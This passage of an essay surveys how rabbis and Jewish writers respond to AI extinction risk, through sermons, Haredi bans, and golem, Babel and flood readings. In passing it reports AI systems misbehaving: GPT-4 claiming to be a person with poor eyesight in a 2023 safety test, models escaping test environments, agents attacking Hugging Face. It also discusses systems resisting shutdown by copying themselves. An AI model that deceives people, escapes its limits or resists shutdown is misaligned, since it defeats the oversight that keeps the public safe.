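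The Jewish Theological Seminary (JTS) in New York, which trains Conservative rabbis, published *Fear and Wonder* (2026) for that year's High Holidays. Uram's *Introduction* (2026) lists AI, antisemitism and the war in Israel as reasons for the year's fear and uncertainty. Only one essay, Lisa Springer's *Lessons from the Desert for an Age of AI*, is about AI, and it does not mention extinction. Springer, a dean at the seminary, trains people to use AI, and some of them tell her they feel terror and helplessness. She puts this down to uncertainty, which makes the brain work harder. Her example is the Israelites, who crossed the desert without a map, following a pillar of cloud and fire that showed them only when to move. She advises readers to choose a few tools, hold on to their values and stay involved, because a boycott would leave the decisions to others. She also asks for a "willingness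 to stop when stopping is right", but doesn't say when that would be.

Her advice suits people worn out by new products but fits the extinction warnings less well, because fear of something uncertain can still be reasonable. Two other essays in the collection discuss Unetaneh Tokef, the High Holiday prayer that asks who will live and who will die in the coming year. They connect it with personal trauma, antisemitism and war, and no contributor applies it to a danger that could kill everyone.

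Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, who heads the ethics centre of the Israeli rabbinical organisation Tzohar, published his Hebrew column *מה אפשר ללמוד מהבינה המלאכותית לקראת הימים הנוראים?* (2026) two days before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It does not discuss extinction either. Cherlow asks in the title what people can learn from AI before the High Holidays, following the example of a Hasidic rabbi who said that he had learned from a baby and a thief. He writes that AI pretends to understand, makes work too easy and tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth, and that people should look for the same faults in themselves. They can also copy its good points, such as trying another approach when someone scolds it. Cherlow is interested in what the flattery shows about people, while AI researchers worry about it because it suggests that training has given a system a goal its makers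 did not intend.

### Why rabbis change the subject

*On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say* (Kalman, 2024) offers two explanations for the turn away from extinction, although it discusses religious leaders and AI in general. David Zvi Kalman, a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute, thinks most religious leaders don't understand the technology well enough to have an informed position. He also warns that a religious group that only repeats what everyone else believes will get lost "in a sea of nodding heads". A rabbi who told a congregation that human extinction would be bad would face both problems.

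A rabbi who talks about human worth can speak from expertise and give congregants something they can do that week, such as visiting a mourner, whereas few of them can test an AI model. If people survive alongside machines that outperform them at everything, they will need a reason to value themselves that doesn't depend on being useful, and Herman and Ross both offer one. Belief in human worth would also make the warnings more serious. If every human life has infinite value, as Herman told his congregation, then even a small chance of losing all of them deserves a great deal of effort to prevent, but that conclusion appears in none of these sermons.

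A listener worried about extinction would not learn whether the rabbi thought it likely or whether God would allow it. Herman asked for safeguards but did not say which ones or who should impose them. The pattern has continued. In eJewishPhilanthropy's *The Re-Humanizing Project*, the creator of RabbiBot recalls "dire warnings about AI's potential to end the world" and then moves on to an experiment in writing sermons. Rabbi Hollander complained in 2026 that Jews were having the wrong conversation about AI.

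### Kalman on humanlike software

Kalman wrote his essay for a Future of Life Institute series on how traditional religions imagine good futures with AI. He writes mainly about the image of God and reaches a different conclusion from the preachers. He does not discuss extinction.

Kalman begins with the Southern Baptist Convention's view that the image of God belongs to biological humans, including embryos, and that no AI could ever be a person. In his reading of Judaism, biological humans have infinite value, but value also depends on what people perceive as human, and borderline cases can have some degree of personhood. He thinks this explains Judaism's complex position on abortion, and also means that people should seriously consider giving some level of personhood to machines that present themselves as people.

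Kalman expects this to protect humans. If people treat humanlike software as worthless, they may come to think less of any person who can do "only" what the software does. He admits that judging value by behaviour could dehumanise people with disabilities, so he proposes a hybrid in which biology and behaviour both count. He does not discuss another risk of his proposal, which is that developers who thought a system was partly a person would have a reason to hesitate before switching it off, and this could be dangerous in an emergency.

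Kalman comes closer to the scientists' concerns when he compares AI developers with God, since both make something in their own image and then worry that it will go wrong. He writes that for developers this is "the alignment problem", and for Jews it is "all of history". Even after God gave the Torah at Sinai, the people in the Bible kept failing to do what was right. Kalman hopes the comparison will give believers some sympathy for God and developers "real trepidation".

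This is more useful to a developer than the sermons are, because it explains why clear instructions may not be enough. The comparison fails on one important point, because God never loses power over human beings in the Bible and can send a flood and start again with Noah's family, whereas developers who lost control of a superintelligence would have no second chance.

### An argument for setting extinction aside

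Most of these speakers stop discussing extinction without explaining why. An exception is Moshe Koppel, a computer scientist who directs DICTA, an Israeli laboratory that builds AI tools for studying Jewish texts. In a 2024 essay for Mosaic, an American Jewish magazine, he wrote that a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity out of malice, out of indifference while pursuing its own interests, or because it misunderstood what its makers wanted. He conceded that "it is indeed possible that this may happen" if someone let AI run real systems without human checks or if it escaped its limits. But he did not want "the sci-fi nerds" to dominate the conversation when there were "more realistic dangers".

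The dangers Koppel considers realistic include chatbots that explain how to make biological weapons, and unemployment that leaves people without a purpose. The first is an odd contrast to extinction, since an engineered disease is one way AI could help kill a very large number of people. The escape he mentioned in passing has also become less far-fetched since models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026.

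Most of the essay is about AI and Judaism. Koppel thinks that the study hall, where adults spend years reading difficult texts in pairs, could show people without jobs how to live well, and that the Sabbath could get them away from their screens. He expects AI to answer routine questions of Jewish law within a few years, but worries that people who rely on it will lose their moral judgement, as drivers who rely on navigation apps forget how to find their way.

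Jewish law also bears on machines that kill. Koppel describes a case that Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish, discussed around 1950, in which a projectile is about to kill many people and someone could divert it so that it kills only one. The Hazon Ish compared this with an older case in which a group can save itself by handing over an innocent person. He suggested that diverting the projectile is a good act with a bad effect, while handing someone over is a bad act even though it saves the group.

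Koppel applies this to a driverless car that must hit either a wall or another vehicle. He doesn't ask how Jewish law would apply to a company that expects to cure diseases but thinks its product might kill everyone. That case would be harder because the company creates the danger itself and the people at risk have not agreed to it.

### The Haredi bans of 2023

Haredi leaders were alarmed about AI before the extinction statement appeared. Cooper (2025), in *Hasidic approaches to AI*, names the rabbinical court of the Skver Hasidim among the first Hasidic authorities to respond. According to JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence*, the court banned AI because of the danger of "the open internet without any filter". Gold reported in *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* that most Hasidic communities in the New York area had forbidden it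 by the end of spring 2023. The Bobover Rebbe (a rebbe is the leader of a Hasidic dynasty) called it "the entranceway to the abyss". On the night the festival of Shavuot ended, three days before the extinction statement, Rabbi Zalman Leib Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of Satmar, begged his followers to keep away from AI.

In June, 25 rabbis, including the heads of major yeshivas (academies of Talmud study), issued a joint proclamation forbidding men, women and children to use chatbots by telephone, text message or computer, even for business. They said that Satan was using AI "to destroy our future by confusing our brains", and that it would bring in heresy and lead its users from small sins to greater ones. Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI* (2023) gives the text in English.

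In parts of the proclamation, the rabbis sounded like the scientists, writing that the danger was great, that people could not yet recognise it and that it would become clear later. But they were writing about the effect "on our souls" and did not mention a threat to human survival. At least one Haredi writer knew what the scientists were saying. Braun (2023) began *Artificial Unintelligence*, an article in a Lakewood magazine, with a quotation that she attributed to AI experts calling for regulation, then turned to the threat to "our youth, our homes, our relationships, and our minds".

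### Lakewood and the argument from toil

On 4 January 2026 Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads the yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York, called an emergency meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey. Elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas attended. In *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, Keene attributes part of the urgency to services that let people text a chatbot from a "kosher" phone, which has no web browser. The rabbis agreed to promote phones that block AI and to hold a day of prayer and fasting on which schools would warn against the technology.

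Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* called the subject of the meeting a "growing and existential spiritual danger". Here "existential" referred to addiction, false relationships with chatbots and serious sins, especially among the young, whereas AI scientists use the word for threats to the survival of humanity. The plan for the fast included the usual Torah reading for public fasts, in which Moses begs God not to destroy Israel after the people worship the golden calf. Because this reading is customary, its inclusion doesn't indicate that the rabbis had physical destruction in mind.

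Their most original argument was about *ameilut*, or toil. Rashi taught that living by the Torah means toiling in its study, and many Haredi men study full time well into adulthood. A Haredi leader told Keene that it would be wrong to get a short Torah talk for the Sabbath table from AI "at the push of a button". He wanted people to open the book, find a question and work out an answer, because "It's not just end result. It's the process." Rabbi Malkiel Kotler drew a legal conclusion at another gathering in Lakewood, four days after the first meeting. He said that Torah learned through AI does not warrant the blessing that Jews say over study, according to Yeshiva World News' *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva*.

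The writer in St John's Wood had made much the same point with a different comment by Rashi. The argument is strong because it still holds if the technology improves, since a chatbot that made no mistakes would remove even more of the toil. For the same reason, it has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, because even a perfectly safe chatbot would spoil Torah study and a system that never touched a Jewish text could still kill everyone. Blocking chatbots on kosher phones keeps them out of Haredi homes, but it would not protect anyone from a system that had escaped its developers' control.

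The bans continued in 2026. In February, senior rabbis of the Gur Hasidim forbade any contact with AI and called it "the evil inclination of our generation", according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). In May, the Satmar Rebbe gave an emergency address to all his institutions. Tikvah's *In Lebanon, Did the U.S. Blink First, or Iran?* (2026) identifies him as Aaron Teitelbaum, the leader of the other Satmar branch. Israel National News quoted him as saying that boys, girls and married students were "descending directly into hell". He said families had once been able to keep computers and videos out of the house, but AI could reach them through any phone. He told his followers to report anyone they knew who used it.

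Some Haredi writers are also concerned about human worth. A June essay in the newspaper Yated (2026) quotes Rabbi Yitzchok Hutner, who wrote that the main source of spiritual impurity in modern times is the belittling of human stature. The writer says humanity lost that stature in stages, first through Adam's punishment and then through the flood. Although the flood nearly destroyed the world, the writer mentions it because it reduced the survivors' stature.

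### Objections to a ban

Other Haredim doubted that a ban would work, and some mocked it. Keene found an Instagram post that called the planned day the first "AI-generated fast". Anonymous readers of Yeshiva World News objected that businesses could not manage without AI, and one asked whether yeshivas would now refuse donations from companies that used it. A parent wanted to know what to look out for, "not a day of fasting". These comments show that there was disagreement, but not how widespread it was. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, also reports that other Haredi groups mocked the ban and argued that AI had kosher uses.

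The Jerusalem Post reported that Rabbi Moishy Goldstein, a Hasid in Brooklyn, created Kosher.Chat, a chatbot with answers suitable for Orthodox Jews, within days of the Skver ban in 2023. In Israel, *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) found AI spreading through Haredi society despite the warnings. Eli Steinberg, a Haredi commentator in Lakewood, was more sympathetic to the rabbis. He told Keene that they faced a problem with no clear answer and were responding as they do to most such problems, with prayer and fasting.

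Gil Student, an Orthodox rabbi, wrote after the Lakewood meeting that a ban would not work in the communities where he lives and teaches. Student (2026) wants schools there to raise keen readers who write with AI without letting it write for them. He shares the Lakewood rabbis' concern for mental effort but disagrees with them about how to protect it.

Rabbi Jacob J. Schacter, a Modern Orthodox historian, did consider the larger danger when he answered the 25 rabbis in a 2023 essay for Sapir. He doubted that AI would become a golem that controlled its makers. He wrote that rabbis had once worried that printing would spread errors, waste time and weaken their authority, and that in 2000 a group of 29 had called the internet the greatest menace ever to face Jewish culture. Most Jews outside the Haredi world had come to accept both. He argued that resisting AI was pointless because humanity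 had never refrained from creating something within its power.

If Schacter is right about that, it should worry him, because it would apply equally to a machine that nobody could control. He admits that comparisons with older technology may fail and that "we are, to some extent, in uncharted territory". He ends by comparing AI with the atomic bomb, writing that many people predicted a global disaster, yet in 80 years the United States has used the bomb only twice, and nobody has ever used the hydrogen bomb in war. That is a real achievement, but there were several near misses, and if one of them had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody alive to look back on it.

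## The golem and the Tower of Babel as Jewish models of dangerous technology

Rabbis who do discuss AI getting out of control usually cite the golem, the clay man of Jewish legend, or the Tower of Babel, though neither story ends in extinction. The golem fits loss of control better, because its maker has to stop it before it does more harm. Babel fits the fear that a few people will use a powerful technology to rule everyone else.

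### The golem from the Talmud to Prague

The oldest version of the golem story is twenty-three words of Aramaic in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b). Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, has just said that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. "You were created by one of our colleagues," Zeira says, as translated in The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025). "Return to your dust!" The man has threatened nobody, and the Talmud gives no reason for destroying him. In this version, one rabbi could destroy a man whom another had made.

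In *The Golem in Berlin*, Schäfer describes medieval pietists in the Rhineland who made golems purely as a ritual. They recited combinations of Hebrew letters over a figure of soil, then recited them backwards to return it to the earth. In later legends, the golem was given the task of defending Jews from persecution. Violence could not kill this golem, and only the rabbi who had made it could end its life.

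The rampaging golem is mostly modern. In *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, published in The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin traces the familiar story of Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, known as the Maharal, to a 1909 book whose author falsely claimed to have found a 300-year-old manuscript. Even that book only hints at a golem out of control. Rubin attributes the rampage to a Grimm tale and to a film and a play from the early 1920s. *AI and the Golem* (2025), an article on the Jewish educational website Aish, claims that something goes wrong in "nearly every version", which is true of the popular retellings but not of the older tradition.

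One exception is a family story recorded by Rabbi Jacob Emden, who died in 1776, about his ancestor Rabbi Eliyahu of Chelm. Eliyahu's golem kept growing until the rabbi "feared that the Golem would destroy the universe". He tore God's name from its forehead and it crumbled, but the golem scarred his face as he did so. In some versions that Schäfer mentions, it buries the rabbi as it collapses. Leiman translates Emden's account in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*. The story fits the AI warnings better than the Prague story does, because everyone is at risk, the danger increases with every delay, and the maker gets hurt while switching his creature off.

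In 1965 Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, named a new computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute "Golem Aleph", or Golem 1. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, he closed his speech by jokingly telling the machine and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

### What the preachers say about switching it off

In *AI, Before it was Cool*, Rabbi Joel Mosbacher (2023) told the Prague golem legend with two endings. The golem moves only while it holds a paper bearing God's name in its mouth, and the Maharal takes the paper out every Friday so it can rest on the Sabbath. One week he forgets, and the golem turns violent and, in some versions, kills him. In the happier ending, he gets the paper back, lays the golem in the synagogue attic and composes a rhyme that will wake it at the end of time.

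Mosbacher told his congregation, "We've put the paper in the mouth of this golem," and he did not think people could take it out again. This is alarming, because removing the paper is the only remedy in the story. But he did not ask what would happen to a town whose rabbi could not reach the golem's mouth. He recommended caution, and controls "where necessary", and spent most of the sermon asking whether people talk to one another any better than chatbots do. He also called AI morally neutral, like a hammer or a match. That comparison does not fit his story well, because a hammer, unlike a golem, does nothing after its owner puts it down.

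In a Yom Kippur sermon at Anshe Emet Synagogue in Chicago, Rabbi Benjy Forester (2025) said the Maharal removed the parchment "just before the Golem went completely off the rails". The timing makes the story reassuring, but Forester did not ask how the Maharal knew when to act. He proposed a "Torah Test" that AI passes when it screens for cancer but fails when people hand it moral decisions or close friendships. He complained that companies and governments were doing too little about AI that spreads lies and violence, and that no institution was strong enough to hold them to account. He did not discuss shutting a system down. His test is based on what people use AI for, so a system that did useful work while pursuing a goal of its own would pass.

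Rabbi Ben Newman argues in *Inscribing the Digital Golem* that the danger lies in careless instructions. In the story, the Maharal's wife asks the golem to bring water but does not tell it when to stop, and it keeps bringing buckets until the house floods. The story resembles Bostrom's paperclip machine, a comparison that Aish also makes. Newman's remedy is to remember to say stop, which he thinks would work because AI is "obedient to the commands we inscribe". The paperclip machine, however, would have a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it. Newman's remedy also depends on people paying attention, which can be difficult. He tells clergy to edit whatever AI writes for them, but his post still contains a chatbot's note offering "a revised, extended Section V".

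*AI Has No Ethical Guardrails. We Can’t Unplug It. Now What?*, by Rabbi Michael Knopf, deals most directly with shutdown. Knopf wrote it in 2026, after the US Defense Department had pressed Anthropic to lift its limits on military use. In his version of the legend, the Maharal wrote *emet*, "truth", on the golem's forehead, so that erasing the first letter would leave *met*, "death", and the creature would fall. Knopf writes that people today have animated a golem "without building in any mechanism of reversal" and without deciding who would have the authority to use one.

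Knopf's point about authority is the more original of the two. The Prague legend leaves the decision to the maker, but Knopf trusts neither Anthropic's chief executive nor the American government to put the public first. The Talmud's version would support his argument better, because Rabbi Zeira, who destroys the creature, had no part in making it, and an AI regulator would be in much the same position.

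Knopf believes that people cannot unplug AI because they depend on it too much. But a country that relied on AI for its hospitals and banks could still switch it off and accept the damage, which would be impossible with a system that resisted shutdown by copying itself beyond anyone's reach. He asks how to live with the new golem "without being destroyed by it", and proposes laws and an international agreement like those on nuclear weapons. He does not consider what would happen if the laws came too late.

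In *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?*, published in the Atlanta Jewish Times, Rabbi Richard Baroff asks whether people could turn AI off for safety, as the Maharal did with his golem. He correctly calls the golem that takes orders too literally an example of the alignment problem. But he leaves the question of turning AI off open and ends by advising care, wisdom and humility.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the golem cannot speak, so it can't lie about what it is doing or talk its maker out of erasing the letter. None of these rabbis discusses this in connection with shutdown. Aish sees AI's command of language as grounds for hope, since people can teach a machine that communicates. But Rabbi Pini Dunner (2025), in *Wrestling with the Future*, recalls a 2023 safety test in which GPT-4 needed a human contractor to solve a puzzle designed to keep robots out. When the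 contractor asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the contractor helped.

### Hoffman's reading of Babel

In Genesis 11, everyone speaks one language. People settle on a plain, learn to bake bricks, and start building a city and a tower with its top in the sky, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God observes that they will now be able to do anything they plan, confuses their speech, and scatters them over the earth. The Bible does not specify what the builders did wrong, and commentators have long offered explanations.

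Rabbi Yair Hoffman's *The Netziv's Warning About ChatGPT and AI's Future*, an April 2026 article for the Orthodox news site VINnews, draws on a reading of the Tower of Babel by Rabbi Naftali Tzvi Yehuda Berlin. Berlin, usually called the Netziv, headed the Volozhin yeshiva in the nineteenth century. He thought the builders' sin was enforced uniformity. In his commentary, available on Sefaria, the tower is a watchtower from which guards could see every settlement and stop anyone from leaving, because people who left might begin to think differently. The commentary also says that the builders burned those who disagreed. Hoffman's quotation is milder, with the builders wanting everyone under "one authority and one way of thinking". According to HaTanakh, a Bible-study website, the Netziv believed that God imposed different languages to prevent the wars that such closed societies would cause.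 Rabbi Jonathan Sacks, the former British chief rabbi, called the Netziv's Babel "the first totalitarianism", according to JTS's *Noah 5785* (2024).

Hoffman sees a close parallel in AI that a handful of companies, governments or individuals could use to shape what billions of people see, think and do. He then turns to a 13-page report by OpenAI on superintelligence. From the report he draws six dangers:

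- the loss of jobs
- wealth collecting in a few hands
- misuse by criminals or hostile states, including biological attacks
- AI acting against human wishes
- governments using AI to crush freedom
- harm to young people

Babel fits the second and fifth of these dangers very well and the fourth badly. Hoffman describes the fourth as building "something so smart that we can no longer control it", but the Netziv's tower never does anything by itself. It is dangerous because the guards control it completely.

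The remedies also conflict. If the problem is concentrated power, the remedy is to spread AI among many owners, as God spread people among many nations. If the problem is loss of control, each additional owner of a superintelligence adds another chance for one to escape, so rival companies and governments would need to agree on common limits. Hoffman supports international cooperation but doesn't mention that the Babel story might be a reason to distrust it. In *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw*, the privacy specialists Jules Polonetsky and Tene (2026), who are lay writers, find the same warning about concentrated power in the story and are wary of "a single global framework for AI".

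Polonetsky and Tene also find a part of the story that fits loss of control better. In a midrash, after God has confused the languages, one builder asks for an axe, his partner hands him a shovel, and he attacks the partner in a rage. Polonetsky and Tene compare this with people who can't correct the world they live in, because machines have designed its markets and institutions and nobody understands them. *Is AI the New Tower of Babel*, an essay on the Hasidic website Chabad.org, is more welcoming to language models. It says the builders failed because they built for fame, with no real purpose, and suggests that AI could help people work together on a better tower.

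### Jacob's preparations and Ezekiel's watchman

Hoffman turns from Babel to Genesis 32 for a response to the danger. In that chapter, Jacob learns that his brother Esau is coming to meet him with four hundred men. According to a midrash, Jacob prepared by praying, sending gifts and getting ready for battle. Hoffman insists that all three preparations have to work together, and that Jacob made them before Esau arrived.

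He matches each one to something in OpenAI's report. Prayer corresponds to moral guidance from outside the industry, including a public say in what values AI should follow. Gifts correspond to diplomacy and a public fund that would give every citizen a share of AI's profits, although Hoffman worries that the fund could turn into socialism. Defence corresponds to stronger auditing, international sharing of information and plans for containing dangerous systems after their release.

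The gifts are the weakest match. Jacob sent his to Esau, whom he feared, whereas the fund would pay citizens and do nothing to pacify a machine. Defence is the strongest match, but a plan to contain a system after its release assumes that people would still be able to contain it. Hoffman, like most of the golem preachers, does not say what people should do if they couldn't. Jacob planned for failure by dividing his people into two camps, so that if Esau destroyed one, the other could escape, but nobody has an equivalent plan for a danger that could reach everyone on Earth.

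Dunner also uses Jacob's story, but he chooses the night before the brothers meet, when a stranger wrestles with Jacob until dawn and injures his hip. He quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that if anyone builds a superhuman AI, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and replies that humanity, like Jacob, always prevails and that "this time will be no different". He recommends teaching AI systems human values and making their decisions easier to inspect, which is unusually specific advice for a rabbi. AI safety researchers work on both, but they don't know whether they will succeed, and Dunner bases his confidence on the wrestling match. Hoffman's choice of episode is more useful, because Jacob prepares for Esau without assuming that he will win.

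Hoffman ends with Ezekiel 33:6, in which a watchman sees the sword coming but does not blow the horn, and God holds him responsible for the death that follows. Following the medieval commentator Radak, Hoffman concludes that anyone who can see a danger and has a platform must speak up. The verse fits Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and warned the public five months later. It gives less guidance to a rabbi who doesn't know whether the AI scientists are right, because Ezekiel's watchman has seen the sword himself.

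### What Hoffman's readers objected

Hoffman's article drew 16 comments. Some readers changed the subject, including two who expected AI to serve the Messiah's arrival. One thought the Netziv had been describing communism, and another asked whether the argument also condemned yeshivas that demand conformity. Two made a more serious case against the comparison with Babel. One of them posted an answer he had asked Claude to write. The other, who signed himself Jj Friedman, posted text that still included a chatbot's offer to "tighten it further".

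Both argued that AI spreads knowledge. According to Claude's answer, translation tools help preserve minority languages, and students far from any yeshiva can now study the Talmud. Friedman added that the Bible never mentions coercion at Babel and that ChatGPT gives different people different answers.

The commenters are right that AI gives many people access to knowledge. But a few companies decide how a chatbot behaves, even when millions of people use it. The comments are a small example, since readers who set out to rebut a rabbi relied on commercial chatbots for much of their argument. Claude's answer included the concession that the danger of a few owners using AI to make everyone think alike "is real". None of this affects the extinction warnings much, because a system that teaches Talmud to a remote village can still escape its developers' control.

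Friedman's objection to the Jacob comparison matters more. Esau was an approaching force that meant harm, he wrote, whereas AI has "no intent no agency no capacity to attack anyone". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which showed that he was wrong about capacity. It is still debatable whether such systems have intentions in the human sense, but a company has to defend its computers in the same way in either case. The attack is not evidence that any model wants to kill people.

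Friedman also attributes more intent to Esau than Genesis does. Jacob knew about the four hundred men but did not know what his brother wanted. When they met, Esau ran to him, embraced him and wept. Jacob had prepared for what Esau could do, and readers don't think he was foolish to prepare even though the attack never came.

### Who survives, and who stops it

The flood, the one biblical disaster that nearly ended humanity, is a better model for extinction than the Tower of Babel. In Genesis Rabbah 38:6, which Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Tower of Bavel* quotes, the rabbis say that the generation of the flood robbed one another and so "not a remnant of them was left", whereas the builders of Babel loved one another and a remnant survived.

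*Are We Building a Tower of Babel?*, by Max Hollander, translates the Netziv's comment on Genesis 11:6 as a warning that the builders, once they had finished the tower, would have suppressed other opinions by force, leading to killing and "violent destruction of the settlement". God stopped them before that happened. Rabbi Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century scholar whom Yeshivat Har Etzion also quotes, saw the scattering as a practical protection too, because when one country persecuted the Jews, they could flee to another. Scattering can protect people from a tyrant, but not from a machine able to kill everyone, because no country would be safe.

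Rubin notes that even a golem that runs wild is eventually tamed, normally by its maker. The Tower of Babel is harder to draw a policy from because God stopped it. In *The New Tower of Babel*, Hollander acknowledges that only divine intervention stopped the tower, but he argues that people today can still walk away from AI. He relies on Radak's comment that after God confused the languages, the people scattered by their own choice. But they left only after God had acted, and people who gave up chatbots would still be exposed to a system that someone else had built. If its makers could not stop it, the only remedy left from these stories would be for God to intervene before the builders finished, as at Babel.

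## Providence, covenant and the Messiah in Jewish responses

Few Jewish writers on AI count on God to prevent human extinction. Several mention God's promise after the flood, but they mostly treat it as a call to behave responsibly, and none says outright that it makes extinction impossible. Messianic hope is more common, especially among Chabad Hasidim. They usually connect AI with the spread of knowledge or the end of work and say little about whether it could kill everyone.

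### Goldschmidt and the meaning of trust

Rabbi Goldschmidt of the Conference of European Rabbis sets out the dangers of AI and then writes that "humankind does not need to be afraid", though he thinks people may be sleepwalking into a future they barely understand. He repeats the argument that AI damages the divine image in people, whether that means the power to choose or the intellect, because they accept its answers instead of weighing them up. He writes that governments are beginning to recognise "the urgency of regulation", but the only measure he asks for is a ban on smartphones in schools.

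Goldschmidt supports this mixture of worry and calm with two sayings. Lithuanian rabbis used to remark that the Torah's first commandment is to think, while the Hasidic masters urged people to have faith that the world's course is for the good. The sayings are compatible if the first applies to people's own minds and the second to the general direction of history. On that reading, rabbis must go on deciding Jewish law themselves and schools must protect children, but they can leave the direction of history to God. Goldschmidt does not mention extinction, and loss of control over AI is hard to place in this scheme because it would change the direction of history but would result from decisions made by engineers and governments.

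Jewish thinkers disagree about what trust in God entitles a person to expect. The Hazon Ish, whose case of the diverted projectile Koppel applied to driverless cars, wrote that trust means believing that nothing happens by chance. He called it an old mistake to think that it means being sure of a good outcome, since nobody knows the future unless a prophet has revealed it. Rabbi Menachem Mendel Schneerson, the Lubavitcher Rebbe, who led Chabad until his death in 1994, taught that people who truly rely on God should expect visible good, and that their trust helps to bring it about. Neither man was discussing AI, but the Hazon Ish's view would leave extinction possible, while the Rebbe's would give believers a reason to expect survival, though survival would depend partly on their trust.

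Trust in God might lead someone to stop worrying about AI and do nothing. It can also accompany hard work, as in Hoffman's account of Jacob, who prayed and prepared for battle. Neither attitude requires believing that extinction is impossible, a belief that could be false however calm the believer feels. Goldschmidt combines trust with effort, but he directs that effort toward protecting children and Torah study. Dunner is more confident about the outcome, but he bases his confidence on Jacob's wrestling match and on earlier technologies that people wrongly feared, not on a divine promise.

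### Rabbis who considered the question directly

In July 2024 a reader asked Rabbi Michael Abraham, an Israeli Talmudist with a doctorate in physics, whether there was a chance that AI would destroy humanity. "There's always some chance," Abraham replied in *The End of Humanity*. He added that it would not take a gang of robots, "just some software that goes off the rails", and that consciousness was irrelevant. Abraham called the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose predictions had prompted the discussion, one of Israel's greatest babblers, but his own answer is close to what the AI scientists fear.

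In *The End of Humanity?*, another answer on his website, Abraham doubted that AI would defeat humanity, because the models lacked freedom of action. This reason became weaker once companies released agents, and those that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had considerable freedom. In January 2025, he wrote in *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Our Future* that the threat usually comes from the people who use a technology. When a reader worried about robots that kill, he replied that this would happen only if people "allow it or want it". A company can allow a disaster without wanting it, by giving a system too much access.

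Abraham does not mention God in any of these answers. This is consistent with his argument that God no longer intervenes in the natural course of events. A rabbi who believed in constant divine intervention might have given the same estimate, but would have had to explain why God would not stop the software.

In January 2026 an interviewer cited Warren Buffett's comparison of AI with the nuclear arms race and asked Rabbi Gil Student whether AI posed a similarly irreversible global risk. Student said that this was outside his expertise and turned to the caution parents need in raising children. He neither affirmed nor denied the danger, and a rabbi who knows little about machine learning could reasonably do the same.

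In *Angelic Intolerance*, a column for the Jewish Press, Rabbi YY Rubinstein (2023) wrote that it was "not unreasonable to be worried" about computers deciding to eradicate people. He warned readers not to assume that a more intelligent being would be kinder, and gave the angels as his example. In the Talmud, God asks them whether to create humanity, and they say no. Rubinstein explains that angels would condemn even Joseph, who resisted temptation all his life, because he hesitated for a fraction of a second before refusing. A being could therefore be cleverer and morally purer than people and still want them dead, which is a useful warning for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by giving it strict moral standards.

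Rubinstein ends by saying that God, unlike AI, aliens and angels, loves people. He does not claim that God's love would stop a machine, and his own example would make that claim hard to defend, since God overruled the angels and later sent the flood. He leaves out the more hopeful ending of the Talmudic story (Sanhedrin 38b), in which the angels tell God after the flood and Babel that they had been right, and God answers with a verse from Isaiah about carrying people even into their old age.

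Another column, The Jewish Vues' *The Pope, the President, and the Jewish View of AI*, uses AI to explain providence, God's care for the world. A century ago the Chafetz Chaim, a leading Eastern European rabbi, wrote that God sends inventions to strengthen weak faith. The telephone, for example, helps people understand how God can hear a prayer from far away. The columnist adds that if a chatbot can answer millions of people at once, God can certainly attend to each of them. This is an argument that God knows and cares about everyone, not that God will keep everyone alive, since believers have always had to accept that people under God's care die in plagues and wars. The columnist also asks for "clear guardrails" and seems to see no conflict between providence and precaution.

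Chabad.org's collection *Judaism and Artificial Intelligence* starts from a similar belief, that the Creator planted every technological advance in the world at the beginning. Its essays cover golems, voice assistants on the Sabbath and whether AI can replace rabbis. The listing for an essay about Microsoft's chatbot Tay includes the question of what an AI takeover would look like, but none of the titles mentions extinction.

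### The promise to Noah

The essayist David Porush (2026), in *Noah's Ark and the Tower of Babel*, brings the rainbow into the debate about AI. He recalls God's promise never to destroy the world again and cites Sforno, a sixteenth-century Italian commentator who thought the sign of that promise was a double rainbow. The outer arc of a double rainbow has its colours reversed. Porush explains the first arc as the promise and the second as a warning that disaster will threaten if people go astray again.

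The promise is a weak guarantee because it comes with a warning, and Porush does not use it as one. He bases his optimism on the history of technology, which he credits with reducing infant deaths and hunger and which he thinks leads towards redemption. He also admits the possibility of "new and more devastating life-ending hazards". "Despite every doomsday prediction, we're still here," he writes, but this would also be true on the day before an extinction.

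The most practical text Porush cites is Deuteronomy 22:8, which requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof. The rabbis extended the law to other hazards, such as wells and unstable walls, and Porush concludes that people who build a technology are responsible for the harm they can foresee. The owner has to build the parapet before anyone falls, and AI safety researchers likewise want safeguards in place before an AI system causes harm. The analogy is limited because nobody knows at what point an AI system would become too capable to control, whereas a builder can see where the roof ends.

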